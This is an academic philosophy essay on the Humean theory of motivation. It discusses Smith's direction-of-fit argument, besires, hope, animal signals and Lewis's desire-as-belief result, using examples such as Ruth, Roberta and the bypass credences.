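May (2013), in *Because I Believe It’s the Right Thing to Do*, states the dispute in terms of ultimate desires, or desires for something not merely as a means. A person with a headache has a reason to want a painkiller, but wants it only as a means to relief. A man with a sudden urge to touch somebody's elbow wants to do it for its own sake, for no reason. Humeans hold that every ultimate desire, like this urge, has no reason behind it. Rationalists such as May hold that a person can have an ultimate desire to do something because she believes that she ought to do it.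 May agrees with Smith that every intentional action requires a desire to do it, and that beliefs lack desire's direction of fit. So someone can accept the teleological argument and still say that Ruth helped ultimately because she believed it was right.

In 1996, James Lenman tried to extend the argument to rule this out. He allowed that a belief could cause a desire without help from another desire, but denied that the belief alone could make the desire rationally intelligible. He used Nagel's example of someone who believes there is no parsley on the moon and therefore wants to put some there. Her belief makes sense of her desire only if she already dislikes something about a moon without parsley. May replies that Smith's premises do not imply this, and that a theory is defective if it makes wanting to do what one believes right as baffling as wanting parsley on the moon.

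The parsley example shows only that some beliefs cannot make sense of a desire. The belief that one ought to do something probably can, because it presents the action as having something in its favour. *Belief and Motivation* (2013) argues that rationality requires people to be motivated to do what they believe they have most reason to do. It adds that people can be motivated because they have such a belief and exercise their capacity for rational agency. A Humean needs an argument about rationality to answer this, but Smith's premises are only about goals.

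Nagel also thought that Humeans could not explain how a desire for an end leads people to take the means. In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay discusses Nagel's example of a thirsty person who puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst has nothing to do with coins, and adding a belief about vending machines does not explain how the belief and the thirst combine. We can imagine a deranged person whose thirst and beliefs lead him to do what he thinks will prevent him from getting a drink. Rationalists conclude that reason has to carry the motivation from the end to the means. Finlay reports that even Smith, the best-known defender of the Humean theory, agrees with them about this. Finlay himself answers that wanting a drink partly consists in being motivated towards whatever you believe will get you a drink, so reason is not needed to connect the two. This seems a good defence of the Humean account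 of the vending machine case. But while it explains how Ruth's desire for people to be fed could lead her to her bank's website, it does not explain how she came to have that desire.

Rationalists have to explain why the same moral belief leads to a desire in some people and not in others. May says that some people just have a disposition to go from the belief to the desire, and that this disposition is not itself a desire because it has no content and sets no goal. That is hard to square with Smith's account of desire. Suppose Ruth is disposed to want, and therefore to do, whatever she believes she ought to do. By Smith's definition, this disposition seems to be a desire to do what she ought. A Humean could accept this result, but only by calling "desire" what a rationalist calls being reasonable, and that would justify the complaint that the Humean wins by definition. Smith does not accept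 it. He holds that a rational person's desires can become more coherent without her first desiring coherence, so he agrees with May on this point.

### Changing the meaning of "direction of fit"

Smith needs a conception of direction of fit that distinguishes belief from desire in a way his opponents can accept, applies to everyone who has a goal, and rules out that a belief alone moves someone. He would be equivocating if he used a different conception for each purpose.

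Smith's reply to Pettit lends some support to the charge that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. He says there that we can "uncontroversially" characterise belief and desire with the metaphor of direction of fit, and then replaces the metaphor with his dispositional analysis. Most of his opponents accept the metaphor. But the later steps of the argument depend on the analysis, which they can reject by citing the driver who sees puddles or the supporter who changes teams.

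Most of Smith's opponents could accept the argument's using a normative conception of direction of fit throughout, but that conception would not easily apply to the hungry cat or rule out a belief's moving someone. The dispositional conception does apply to the cat, but on that conception a state has a direction of fit only in relation to some content. To conclude that Ruth's goal cannot be a belief with a different content, Smith has to treat direction of fit as belonging to the state as a whole.

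Smith could avoid equivocating by using the dispositional conception throughout and arguing separately that no moral belief is also a disposition to act. He does argue for this, on the grounds that depressed people can keep their moral beliefs while losing the desires that used to go with them. This is probably his best reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on how we explain such cases, and an anti-Humean can say that depression prevents a belief from having its normal effect.

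Humeans often assume that desires are necessary for motivation because desires have some essential feature, such as their direction of fit, that enables them to motivate and that beliefs cannot have. They could assume this even if they agreed on what direction of fit was. Arruda (2019), in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, argues that the assumption faces counterexamples, and that the natural replies to them imply that it is false. Desires have features that enable them to motivate, but only contingently.

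The wish that pi were a rational number has the direction of fit of a desire, if it has one at all, yet it doesn't move anyone to act. A Humean will naturally say that a desire motivates only if it is strong enough and the person thinks she can do something about it. But then direction of fit alone is not enough to enable a state to motivate. The Humean could reply that desires essentially have the power to motivate, even though they do so only in suitable conditions, just as petrol is essentially flammable even if nobody lights it. This may save the special feature of desires, but an anti-Humean can then ask whether moral beliefs also have this power and motivate only rational people.

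### Explanations that mention no desire

People often explain an action by saying that the person thought it was right, and May takes such explanations as evidence against the Humean theory. In 2010, for example, Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed to pardon the singer Jim Morrison for allegedly lewd behaviour at a 1969 concert, and said he was doing it simply because he thought it was right. A web search gave more than 35 million results for phrases like "because she thought it was the right thing to do" and "because it was the right thing to do", compared with 4.5 million for phrases like "because he wanted to do the right thing". May holds that we should take people literally unless we have a reason not to, so Humeans have to show that there is always a desire behind the belief.

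This is weak evidence. About half of the larger figure comes from "because it was the right thing to do", which mentions neither a belief nor a desire. People also leave out obvious desires. If someone says a man went to the kitchen because he thought there was beer there, nobody concludes that he didn't want any.

May has a better argument, based on an example from Stephen Darwall's book *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about the plight of textile workers in the southern United States. Shocked, she comes to believe that she ought to help, and starts spending a few hours a week promoting a boycott. If her belief could move her only with the help of an earlier desire, the most plausible candidate seems to be a desire to do whatever is right. But Smith himself has objected to this kind of explanation. He imagined a friend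 who becomes a utilitarian after reading Peter Singer and helps strangers as much as his family, but later changes his mind and favours his family again. Smith thought it would distort the case to say that the friend was acting all along on a desire to do whatever is right. May makes the same objection to the Humean's explanation of Roberta. It is also unclear how she acquired such a general desire, since a Humean cannot say that she reasoned her way to it.

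Pettit and Smith's distinction between the foreground and background of deliberation helps the Humean. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, accepts the distinction and compares desires to beliefs. When we reason about what is true, we normally start from what we believe, not from the fact that we believe it. If a woman wonders whether her train has left, she reasons from the time, but her belief about the time still helps explain her conclusion. Similarly, Roberta may have a desire that helps explain her decision even if she thinks only about the workers.

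Desires can also be in the foreground. A man might give money to a street musician only to get rid of a nagging urge to do so, and he would be just as happy with a pill that removed the urge. Roberta would not want such a pill, because she is concerned about the workers and not her own state of mind. But this leaves open whether she has a desire in the background. Pettit and Smith's distinction therefore shows that Roberta's silence about her desires is not evidence against the Humean theory, but it is not evidence for the theory either.

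Darwall thinks Humeans pay too little attention to the difference between having a goal and taking something as a reason. A cat that meows for food has a goal, and so does Roberta, but she also takes the workers' treatment to count in favour of the boycott. Darwall thinks the dispute over whether motivating reasons are facts or states of mind is partly verbal. Smith can use "motivating reason" for Roberta's state of mind and "agent's reason" for the fact in light of which she acts. But Roberta's desire and means–end belief do not seem to explain what it is for her to act in light of that fact, since the cat has both kinds of state too.

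Darwall also agrees with Dancy that people generally desire things for reasons, as when someone wants to understand a subject because it seems worth understanding. If so, citing a person's desire often leaves out part of the explanation. This suggests that Smith's principle misses much of what is distinctive about people who act for reasons. It does not refute the principle, which is supposed to apply to cats as well as people.

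### Desires that nobody notices

If people can have desires that they neither feel nor think about, it may be unclear what could count against the Humean theory. Suppose Ruth sincerely denies having any desire to help. A Humean can say that she has one but has not noticed it.

Some people with clinical depression say that they want to do things but have no motivation to do them. Steven Swartzer has used such reports to argue that people can have desires that don't motivate them, which is a problem for Smith's view that desires are dispositions to act. Humeans can respond in a similar way, by saying that these people are motivated but mistake weak motivation for none. Swartzer grants that this is possible. But if people can be wrong both about what they want and about how strongly it motivates them, it is hard to see how anything they say about themselves could be evidence against the theory.

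This seems less damaging to Smith than it first appears. He is trying to say what it is to have a motivating reason. If his premises are true, no observation will refute his conclusion, just as no observation will refute the claim that triangles have three sides. He also cannot attribute hidden desires to people whenever he likes. On his account, Ruth wants people to be fed only if she would have acted differently had she thought something else would feed them, and we can try to find out whether she would have.

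But an anti-Humean can agree that Ruth has this disposition. The disagreement is over whether she has it because she believes that she ought to help. Even if she stopped giving after we persuaded her that she has no duty to strangers, a Humean could say that she had been acting on a desire to do whatever she ought, and that she no longer thinks giving would satisfy it. Humeans need some other kind of evidence to show that a desire was there before the moral belief.

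### Sinhababu's case from feelings and attention

Sinhababu defends the Humean theory as the best explanation of how human beings deliberate and act, and does not claim that it is true of every possible agent. He also says enough about desire to answer the charge that the word covers anything that moves us. According to Sinhababu, a desire motivates someone more when it is stronger and when the action seems more likely to succeed. It causes pleasure when its object comes to seem more likely and displeasure when its object comes to seem less likely, and it directs attention to things associated with its object. Desires also come in two "flavors". Someone who wants a delicious meal feels delight or disappointment, while someone who wants not to miss a flight feels relief or anxiety.

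Vivid images also make desires stronger. Sinhababu takes this idea from Hume, who illustrates it with a story about ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greeks' ships. The Athenians asked him to tell it only to Aristides, who reported that the plan would be very advantageous but unjust, and they unanimously rejected it. Hume thought they did so because "advantage" is too general an idea to picture vividly, not because they had a great passion for justice. They might have voted differently if they had been able to imagine destroying enemy ships.

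This account can be tested. If Roberta wants to help the workers, she should be pleased when the boycott gains support and more likely to notice where her clothes come from. Sinhababu takes her shock and dismay at the film as evidence that she already wanted other people not to suffer. He does not attribute to her a general desire to do what is right, so he avoids May's objection to that desire.

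May answers that we can stipulate that Roberta's moral belief helps to cause her action, and that Humeans still have to explain why this could not happen without an earlier desire. But Sinhababu claims only that human beings are not psychologically capable of acting on a moral belief without such a desire, and a made-up example cannot show that they are.

However, a rationalist would also expect most of Sinhababu's evidence. If Roberta's belief produced a new desire to help, that desire would presumably affect her feelings and attention as other desires do. We therefore need to know what she was like before she had the belief. Her dismay during the film is the right kind of evidence, but a rationalist can say that she felt it because she was beginning to see that the workers' treatment was wrong.

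Ruth, who felt no sympathy when she gave, is a harder case for Sinhababu than for Smith. If she also felt no pleasure on learning that people had been fed, and no displeasure on learning that they had not, Sinhababu would have reason to doubt that she wanted them to be fed, even though she sent the money. Such a case would count against his theory, so it is not immune to evidence.

### Is the Humean theory simpler?

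When Humeans and rationalists can both explain a case, Humeans often say that theirs is the simpler explanation. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) reconstructs this argument and criticises it. The paper takes a theory to be simpler, in the relevant sense, if it invokes fewer *kinds* of thing. For example, explaining sightings of the Loch Ness monster by logs in the water is simpler than explaining them by an unknown kind of animal. The number of individual things does not matter, since nobody should prefer a theory of action just because it counts fewer events as actions.

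*How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* argues that the Humean theory is no simpler than theories on which beliefs or besires cause actions. It quotes Sinhababu's claim that opponents who think other states can motivate must accept "additional types of causal powers". So the comparison depends on whether we count kinds of state or causal powers. A theory on which beliefs can motivate without desires needs no kind of state that Humeans reject, but it gives beliefs an additional power.

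May's rationalism differs even less from the Humean theory. Humeans accept that a belief can lead to a new desire and make sense of it, as when someone with a headache learns that a painkiller would help and so wants one. As May points out, the rationalist only denies that a belief always needs an earlier desire to do this.

*How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* also argues that a plausible version of the Humean theory is unlikely to be very simple. Sinhababu's desires, with their many effects and two flavours, seem to support this, though a rationalist presumably needs desires with the same features. May doubts that simplicity is much of a guide in psychology, citing memory, which psychologists have divided into several kinds with different functions. Humeans could reply that these are all kinds of memory, just as there can be different kinds of desire. Even if simplicity matters,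 it can only decide between theories that explain the evidence equally well, and May and Sinhababu disagree about whether their theories explain Roberta equally well.

### Which version of the theory survives?

Smith's argument gives good support to the claim that whoever acts for a reason is in a state that disposes her to bring something about. But Nagel and May accept it. Smith's own principle is stronger, because it makes a desire part of what motivates the person. The principle is plausible if her goal is a real disposition that guides what she does, but she could still have acquired the desire by forming a moral belief. To conclude that her moral belief was not itself the goal-directed state, Smith also needs the premise that no belief can be such a state.

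Wallace identified a still stronger principle, that reasoning can produce a desire only if it starts from one. Sinhababu argues that if this is true of human beings, we have to give up either the claim that moral judgements are beliefs or the claim that they necessarily motivate. Smith could not then keep both claims by saying that moral beliefs rationally produce desires. But his teleological argument does not support this principle, which depends on evidence about human psychology. So far, that evidence seems to fit about equally well with Roberta having always wanted other people not to suffer and with her having come to want this because of what she believed.

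## Could one state be both a belief and a desire?

Even if Smith's three premises are all true, Ruth's belief that she ought to help could still be the desire he concludes she has. An anti-Humean could welcome that, since nobody could then fully share the belief without having the desire. So Smith has to argue that no single state has both directions of fit.

### The virtuous person

John McDowell described people who seem to be in such states in two papers of the late 1970s. Suppose a kind man is about to leave for a party when a friend calls, plainly miserable, and he stays home to talk. According to McDowell, the way the man sees the situation is enough to explain why he stays. We can add that he wanted to comfort his friend, but only because we already understand what he saw in staying. Another man might agree that the friend is miserable and go to the party anyway. McDowell would say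 that this man does not see the situation quite as the kind man does. Neither does someone who stays but has to struggle to do so, because for the kind man the party is no longer any reason to leave. McDowell says such reasons are "silenced" rather than outweighed.

The kind man could be wrong about the situation, since his friend might be playing a joke. His view of it should therefore fit the facts, as a belief should, but it also moves him to act, as a desire does. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires" in a 1980s essay on the legacy of emotivism. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, points out that the name need not refer to a mysterious new state of mind, because if moral beliefs can move people on their own, besires are just moral beliefs.

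### Vanishing and enduring at once

Smith's first argument is that the idea of a besire is "just plain incoherent". Suppose a woman is in a single state that is both the belief that the window is shut and the desire that it be shut, and she sees that it is open. On Smith's definitions, the state should tend to disappear because it is a belief, but also to endure and get her to shut the window because it is a desire.

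It may be too strong to call a state with both directions of fit incoherent, since a thing can have opposed tendencies, like a boat that the tide pushes one way and the wind another. Laitinen, in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, concludes only that the two tendencies would cancel out, making the state useless for getting mind and world to match.

Laitinen also gives a version of the argument for people who think of direction of fit as a rule about what should change. Suppose a single list served as both the shopper's list and the detective's record in Anscombe's example, and it said "bananas" when there were none in the basket. Bananas should then go into the basket, and "bananas" should also come off the list. Bananas would then be in the basket but not on the list, so both should change again, and so on for ever.

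This endless oscillation occurs only if the shopper makes both changes together. If the shopper puts the bananas in first, the list and the basket match, and there is no reason to cross anything out. But Laitinen also says that each direction of fit makes one way of removing a mismatch wrong. For example, a detective must not correct his record by slipping bananas into the man's basket. If a list had both directions of fit, each repair would therefore be both required and wrong, whichever came first. This seems a better argument, and it does not depend on the oscillation.

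Laitinen mainly argues against Searle's theory of institutions. Searle holds that when a group declares that squirrel pelts are money, the declaration represents them as money and thereby makes them money, so it has both directions of fit with the same content. Laitinen replies that bringing something about is different from having a direction of fit. A stone can break a window without having a direction of fit. People's belief that squirrel pelts are money may help make the pelts money while remaining only a belief.

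An anti-Humean could also use this distinction. If a belief can have effects without having desire's direction of fit, then perhaps Ruth's moral belief led her to visit her bank's website without being a besire. Smith would answer that her belief would then explain what she did only as the stone explains the broken window, without showing what she was trying to achieve. His first premise requires a goal, so an anti-Humean who accepts his first two premises needs a belief with desire's direction of fit.

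### Two contents

The usual reply to Smith is that his argument shows at most that the belief that *p* cannot be a desire that *p*, so the belief could still be a desire for something else. Laitinen credits this reply to Huw Price, who made it in 1989, and says that most philosophers now seem to accept it. Little used it in *Virtue as knowledge* (1997) to defend the view that a virtuous person is moved by what she knows.

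In Bromwich's example, a person believes that adultery is wrong. She would give up this belief if she came across a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, but not to make adultery wrong. If she notices that she has begun to flirt with a colleague, her belief endures and may get her to stop. By Smith's own tests, her state is coherently both a belief that adultery is wrong and a desire to be faithful.

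Laitinen accepts this reply for moral beliefs but points out that it cannot help Searle, because the declaration is supposed to bring about exactly what it represents. Archer's account, on which no attitude can have both the logic of an assertion and the logic of an order, does not clearly rule out both sorts of besire. In the moral case, the thought that adultery is wrong has the logic of an assertion, while the thought of being faithful has the logic of an order. A defender of Archer could reply that these must be two attitudes because their logic differs, but that would settle only how to count attitudes, not whether anyone could have the first without the second.

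The reply leaves the anti-Humean to explain why a belief about adultery can move someone by itself when most beliefs, such as those about turtles, do not seem to. Bromwich answers that *all* beliefs have this power. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are an endangered species of marine turtle. When a colleague asks whether she knew that flatbacks were endangered, Margot shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive. She says she had not realised that any marine turtles were dying out. She then reads an article about flatbacks with no expectations about what it will say, and is not surprised when it contradicts her. It is hard to see in what sense Margot believes that flatbacks are endangered. Bromwich concludes that having a belief involves being disposed to act, think, feel and expect things as if it were true.

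Humeans can agree with nearly all of this. Expecting an article to say something and drawing a conclusion are not actions. Nodding in answer to a question is an action, but people who nod usually want to give a truthful answer, and Bromwich rules out only that Margot wants to deceive or to be submissive. What people do because they believe that flatbacks are endangered also depends on what they want. A conservationist may start a petition, while a dealer in turtle shells may raise his prices. Both act as if their belief were true. If moral beliefs moved us only in this way, believing that adultery was wrong would make a loyal wife more faithful and might make someone who enjoys doing wrong more adulterous. McDowell needs a belief that moves people in a *particular* direction, and the belief about turtles does not do this. So the anti-Humean probably has to say that moral beliefs are special.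 That may not be so bad, because the belief that one ought to do something, unlike the belief about turtles, is about what to do.

### Pulling the two halves apart

Smith's second argument allows that besires are coherent but denies that moral beliefs are besires. If they were, he says, it would be impossible to believe that an act was right without being in a desire-like state directed at doing it. But people seem to do this all the time. Smith draws on Michael Stocker's observation that depression can remove someone's motivation without changing her view of what is valuable. He thinks even a virtuous person could lose her motivation in this way while still knowing everything that used to move her.

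Smith also denies that we need besires to explain why virtuous people reliably do what they judge right. He argues that they do so because having certain desires is part of being virtuous. If a virtuous person lost those desires, she would no longer be virtuous, but she might keep her beliefs about what is right.

Bromwich replies that Smith asserts this without arguing for it. We know from ordinary experience only that depressed people who are not moved to do things *say* they still believe they ought to do them. They may not fully believe or understand what they are saying. She thinks Smith is begging the question until he shows that their moral judgement is unimpaired. She adds that in many studies depressed people had irrational thoughts and took an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future.

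Smith does need an argument here, but these studies give Bromwich only limited support. A woman may be wrong to think that she is worthless and that nothing will ever improve, but still be right to think that she ought to telephone her mother. If she lies in bed reproaching herself for not telephoning, it is hard to believe that she doesn't realize she ought to. McDowell could say that she no longer sees her mother's loneliness as she used to. That may be true, but if our only evidence is that she stays in bed, nothing could count against his view. Critics of the Humean theory make the same complaint about its appeal to desires that nobody notices.

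The anti-Humean has a better reply, which Bromwich mentions in a note and rejects. A belief involves many dispositions, and it might survive the loss of some of them if enough remain. The woman in bed still draws conclusions from her belief that she ought to telephone, still feels guilty, and would tell her brother that he ought to telephone too. Her belief has stopped moving her, but it does not follow that a separate desire moved her when she used to telephone every Sunday. Swartzer (2011) makes a related point in a dissertation defending the view that beliefs can motivate. Philosophers often treat people who are unmoved by their moral judgements as evidence for the Humean theory, but people are not always moved by their desires either, and nobody infers from this that desires can motivate only with some further state.

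Bromwich rejects the weaker view because it allows someone to make a moral judgement without being motivated, and she wants motivation to be part of what it is to make one. But the Humean theory says that a belief *never* moves anyone without a distinct desire, and one can deny this without claiming that moral beliefs always move people.

### Hunger and thirst

The two sides disagree about moral beliefs, so a nonmoral example of a besire would help. Swartzer proposes the appetites, although Hume had offered thirst as an example of something that represents nothing. Swartzer considers the hypothesis that hunger and thirst are ways of perceiving the body's needs, somewhat as people can feel the position of their limbs without looking. Thirst makes people want to drink, and on this hypothesis it would also represent them as needing water. Like any perceptual experience, it could be misleading.

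If this hypothesis is right, a state that represents how things are can motivate someone directly. But thirst is not a *belief* that one needs water. A patient may believe her doctor's assurance that she has had plenty to drink and still be thirsty, just as the driver still sees puddles on a road she believes to be dry. Smith's claim is about beliefs, so he could accept that some perceptions are also desires. Still, the example weakens the general suspicion that a state cannot both represent the facts and motivate.

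Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that hunger is purely a desire to eat, whereas one might take an itch to be both a sensation that indicates a part of the body and a desire to scratch it. A man absorbed in a difficult paper may be hungry without noticing, and then his hunger does not make him eat. If he notices it but is due at an examination, he can put off eating without much effort. Matthen takes this to show that hunger normally works by giving people a reason to choose to eat, unlike an addiction or a habit. He also holds that hunger serves a forward-looking strategy, as when an animal curls up in cold air before its body has cooled. This seems to count against Swartzer's hypothesis. If hunger regularly comes before the body is short of energy, it would often falsely indicate a need, though it would still be a sensible prompt to eat.

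Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, denies that hunger is even a desire. He classes it as a basic drive, and relies on experiments on how animals learn the value of food. *On the origin of the reward function* describes one in which the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, and later fed some of them until they were full. In experiments of this kind, the full rats slow down at once only if they have already eaten that food on a full stomach and found it less appealing. If they had been pressing out of hunger for the food, one would expect them to slow down at once even without that experience. Hunger seems to affect what rats want by changing how rewarding food is when they eat it, not by itself setting the goal of getting this food.

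Matthen thinks his disagreement with Butlin is really about what it is for one desire to derive from another. He may be right, since a rat could want to eat and still have to learn which foods are worth working for. In *How thirst compels*, Fulkerson (2023) argues that thirst motivates in several ways and that no single mechanism explains its force. If so, "thirst" may not name one state, and it may be a mistake to ask whether thirst is one state with two directions of fit.

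### Hope

It seemed plausible that the examination candidate's hope was a compound of a belief and a desire. Fileva (2021), in *A State of Besire*, argues that hope is a single state with both directions of fit. Suppose a novelist who has self-published a book and sold twenty copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, as a belief can be, whereas merely wanting the prize would not be. But hope also aims at its own fulfilment, which is why we say that hopes are fulfilled or dashed.

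Fileva thinks this is coherent even though hope has only one content, because a state can respond differently to different amounts of evidence. If Brown's boss tells him that he will not get a pay rise, he will probably stop believing that he will get one, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next pay slip, in case she changes her mind. So hope persists despite strong contrary evidence, as a desire does, but ends when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief does.

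This is an ingenious answer to the incoherence argument, but it leaves out the disposition to bring about what one wants, which is half of Smith's definition of desire. A state is not like a desire just because it persists despite strong evidence. If it were, Fred's conviction that it will not rain would be partly a desire for a dry day.

Fileva argues that hope is not a compound of belief and desire by describing two people, Vera and Alex, who receive lottery tickets for their birthdays. Both want to win and believe that they might but probably won't. Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw. Vera does not let herself hope, because she does not want to be disappointed. They have the same belief and desire, so hope must be something more than the two combined.

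The example seems to show that hope is more than a belief and a desire. But what Alex has and Vera lacks could be a habit of dwelling on the prize. Hope would then be a compound of belief, desire and habit rather than a single state with two directions of fit. Fileva also says that hoping for something entails desiring it, so a Humean can say that whenever someone acts out of hope, a desire moves them. Fileva is more interested in whether the mind contains only two kinds of state than in the Humean theory, and on that question hope may well be a counterexample to Smith.

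### Signals that report and direct

Ruth Millikan found the clearest candidates among animals. In a 1995 paper she called them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the Doctor Dolittle creature with a head at each end. When a hen finds food, her call both reports that there is food here and directs her chicks to come and eat. Similarly, a honeybee's dance shows other bees where there is nectar and sends them to it. Millikan thought of such a signal as a single representation with both functions, rather than a report joined to a separate order. The chicks can respond to the call without first learning from it that there is food and then combining this information with a wish to eat. She thought that such signals were more primitive than pure reports and pure orders, and that many states inside animals worked in the same way. Stored action values in learning theory, which estimate how much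 reward an action will bring and are also used to select actions, may be a further example.

These signals have both directions of fit on Millikan's account of function, with a different content for each. If the hen calls when there is no food, her call is false. If there is food but the chicks stay where they are, the call is true as a report but fails as an order. Laitinen's argument does not apply, because no mismatch requires changing both the signal and the world.

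A Humean might say that the chicks come only because they are hungry, so a desire is needed. This is plausible for chicks, but less so for an animal that bolts whenever it hears an alarm. We could credit that animal with a standing desire for safety, but for Smith a desire is a disposition to act differently as one's beliefs change. If the animal always runs for the same hole, we have no evidence that it has such a disposition.

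So some states do seem to both describe and direct, but they are typical of animals that respond to a signal in a fixed way. Millikan thought that an animal needs to represent facts and goals separately to combine them in new ways, as Ruth does when she works out how to get money to people in a famine. Smith's argument is about agents who act on means–end beliefs, and a creature that simply bolts may have no motivating reason in his sense. Millikan did suggest that some human states work like the hen's call, including intentions and thoughts about what "one does" or "doesn't do". A child who learns that we don't eat peas with our fingers learns a fact about local customs and, apparently at the same time, learns to use a fork. The child's thought is closer to a moral belief than the hen's call is. But an anthropologist can learn the same fact and go on using her fingers, and a Humean will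 say that the child has a desire to conform that the anthropologist lacks.

### One state or two?

Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, argues that we cannot properly assess besire theories of moral judgement unless we distinguish different types and interpretations of besires. It matters especially for Smith that a single state could be both a belief and a desire without the belief guaranteeing the desire. Suppose that one state of Ruth's brain makes it true both that she believes she ought to help and that she wants to. Someone might call that state a besire. But if another person could have the same belief and not want to help, the state poses little threat to the Humean view, because the doctrine of distinct existences is about whether believing something guarantees a desire, not about how many brain states there are.

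We can also count the states in other ways. If we count functional roles, Ruth is in two states, because believing and wanting have different roles. If we count whatever plays those roles, she may be in only one. How she would act doesn't seem to depend on which way we count.

The two sides disagree about whether there are moral beliefs that can move a person without a separate desire, meaning one she could have lacked while believing exactly the same thing. The reply about contents shows that such a belief is possible, and the hen's call shows that a single natural representation can play both roles, but neither shows that Ruth's belief was like this. To find out, we would need to compare her with someone who shared her view of the famine but kept his money, and we would need to establish that he shared it without relying on whether he gave. We could look at what he noticed in the news reports,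 what he inferred from them and what he told his children about people in need. If he matched Ruth in all of this and was still unmoved, without being depressed or exhausted, it would be hard to maintain that her belief was enough to move her. If people like him always turned out to have missed something, McDowell would have better evidence than he has now.

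## Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

An anti-Humean who thinks that Ruth's moral belief moved her could say, without positing besires, that every ordinary desire is a belief about what is good or what one has reason to do. On this view, even wanting a biscuit is believing that it would be good to have one, or that there is some reason to. Ruth did want to help, and her desire to help was her belief that she had reason to.

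If this is right, Smith's teleological argument may be sound, but it would not show that beliefs cannot motivate, because the desire that moved Ruth would be a belief. Smith would be wrong only in his further claims that no belief has world-to-mind direction of fit and that beliefs and desires are distinct existences.

David Lewis, an American philosopher who accepted the Humean theory, imagined someone who votes to hire a candidate he dislikes because he believes it would be good, all things considered, to hire her. Lewis held that desires can be cold as well as warm, and that the voter acts on a cold one, though his belief may seem to have overcome his desires. An anti-Humean can agree, and add that this cold desire just is the voter's belief about what would be good. To argue against this view, Lewis restated it as a claim about numbers.

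### The thesis and the theorem

Decision theorists describe a rational person's state of mind with two functions. Her credence function, C, gives a number between 0 and 1 for how confident she is in each proposition. Her value function, V, gives a number for how desirable she finds it. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is *given that it is true*:

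V(A) = the sum, over all the possibilities S, of V(A and S) × C(S given A)

How much a woman wants to go for a walk tomorrow depends on how likely she thinks rain is, given that she goes. Whether it would rain if she stayed in makes no difference.

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) state exactly what Lewis called the desire-as-belief thesis. For every proposition A, there is a proposition Å ("A-halo") such that V(A) = C(Å) for every rational person, where V(A) is how strongly the person desires A and C(Å) is their confidence in Å. We can read Å as "A is good". If V runs from 0 to 1, then on this thesis someone who is 70 per cent confident that a new bypass would be good must desire it to degree 0.7. Lewis thought it made no difference whether we speak of desires necessarily connected to beliefs, beliefs that function as desires, or states that are both, so he meant his result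 to count against besires too.

He published a rather complicated proof in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) presents a version of the simpler proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. According to the thesis, the desirability of A equals the credence that A is good, both before and after a rational person learns something.
2. The desirability of A is an expectation conditional on A. If she learns something that rules out only possibilities in which A is false, its desirability should stay the same.
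3. Learning A itself rules out only such possibilities. So her credence that A is good must be the same given A as it was before, which makes A and Å independent.
4. Learning "A or A is good" also rules out only possibilities in which A is false, so the desirability of A again stays the same.
5. But everything that this disjunction rules out is a possibility in which A is *not* good. So her credence that A is good goes up.
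6. The two numbers are no longer equal, and the thesis is false.

People quite often say things like this disjunction, though it sounds like an odd thing to learn. Suppose a resident has credence 1/2 that the council will build a bypass and credence 1/2 that it would be good, and treats the two as independent. A planner she trusts tells her, "Either they'll build it or they'll miss out on something good." This rules out the possibility that they won't build it and it wouldn't be good, so she now has credence 1/3 in each of the other three possibilities.

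| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds it, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council builds it, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not build it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not build it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the bypass is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But in the possibilities where the council builds it, the bypass is still as likely to be good as not. Its desirability is therefore still 1/2, although according to the thesis it should now be 2/3.

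The planner's remark made her more confident that the bypass was good only by assuring her that the bypass would be good if the council did *not* build it. That gives her no reason to look forward to its being built. If she now heard that building was about to start, her credence that the bypass was good would fall back to 1/2.

Weakening the thesis so that the two numbers need only be close or proportional does not help, because, as Hájek and Pettit point out, new information can drive them far apart in either direction. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) adds a further negative result, stated in its title.

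### Four ways out

Campbell (2017) observes in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis's critics have generally accepted his argument and tried to show that less follows from it than one might think. Campbell thinks the argument is unsound.

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed an early solution: making the belief conditional as well. The desirability of A would then equal the credence that A is good *given A*. For the resident, this credence is 1/2 both before and after the planner's remark, so there is no conflict. This is also a natural view for an anti-Humean, since the resident cares whether the bypass would be good if the council built it.

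Lewis replied by considering possibilities specified in every detail, including what is good in them. Given such a possibility, everyone's credence that it is good must be 1 or 0, whatever their opinions. So if Price's equation holds, all rational people must put the same value on any given fully specified possibility. They can disagree only about which possibility is actual. In effect, they share one basic desire, for things to be good, and use their other beliefs to work out how to satisfy it. Lewis called this "Desire by Necessity", and thought it was anti-Humean but not in the right way. Smith described a similar rationalist, who thinks that all fully rational people already want to promote what others want. Desire by Necessity will disappoint anti-Humeans who hoped that Ruth could acquire a basic desire by coming to believe something, but not those who only wanted certain desires to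 be rationally required.

Hájek and Pettit's way out depends on Lewis's requirement that, for each A, a single proposition Å work for every rational person. Suppose instead that "good", like "here", can contribute something different for each person who uses it, so that what someone believes when she believes that the bypass is good depends on her own state of mind. On the subjectivist theory that G. E. Moore described, for example, she believes that she approves of it. When the planner's remark changes her credences, it may also change which proposition "The bypass is good" expresses for her. Lewis's proof does not apply, because it keeps that proposition fixed.

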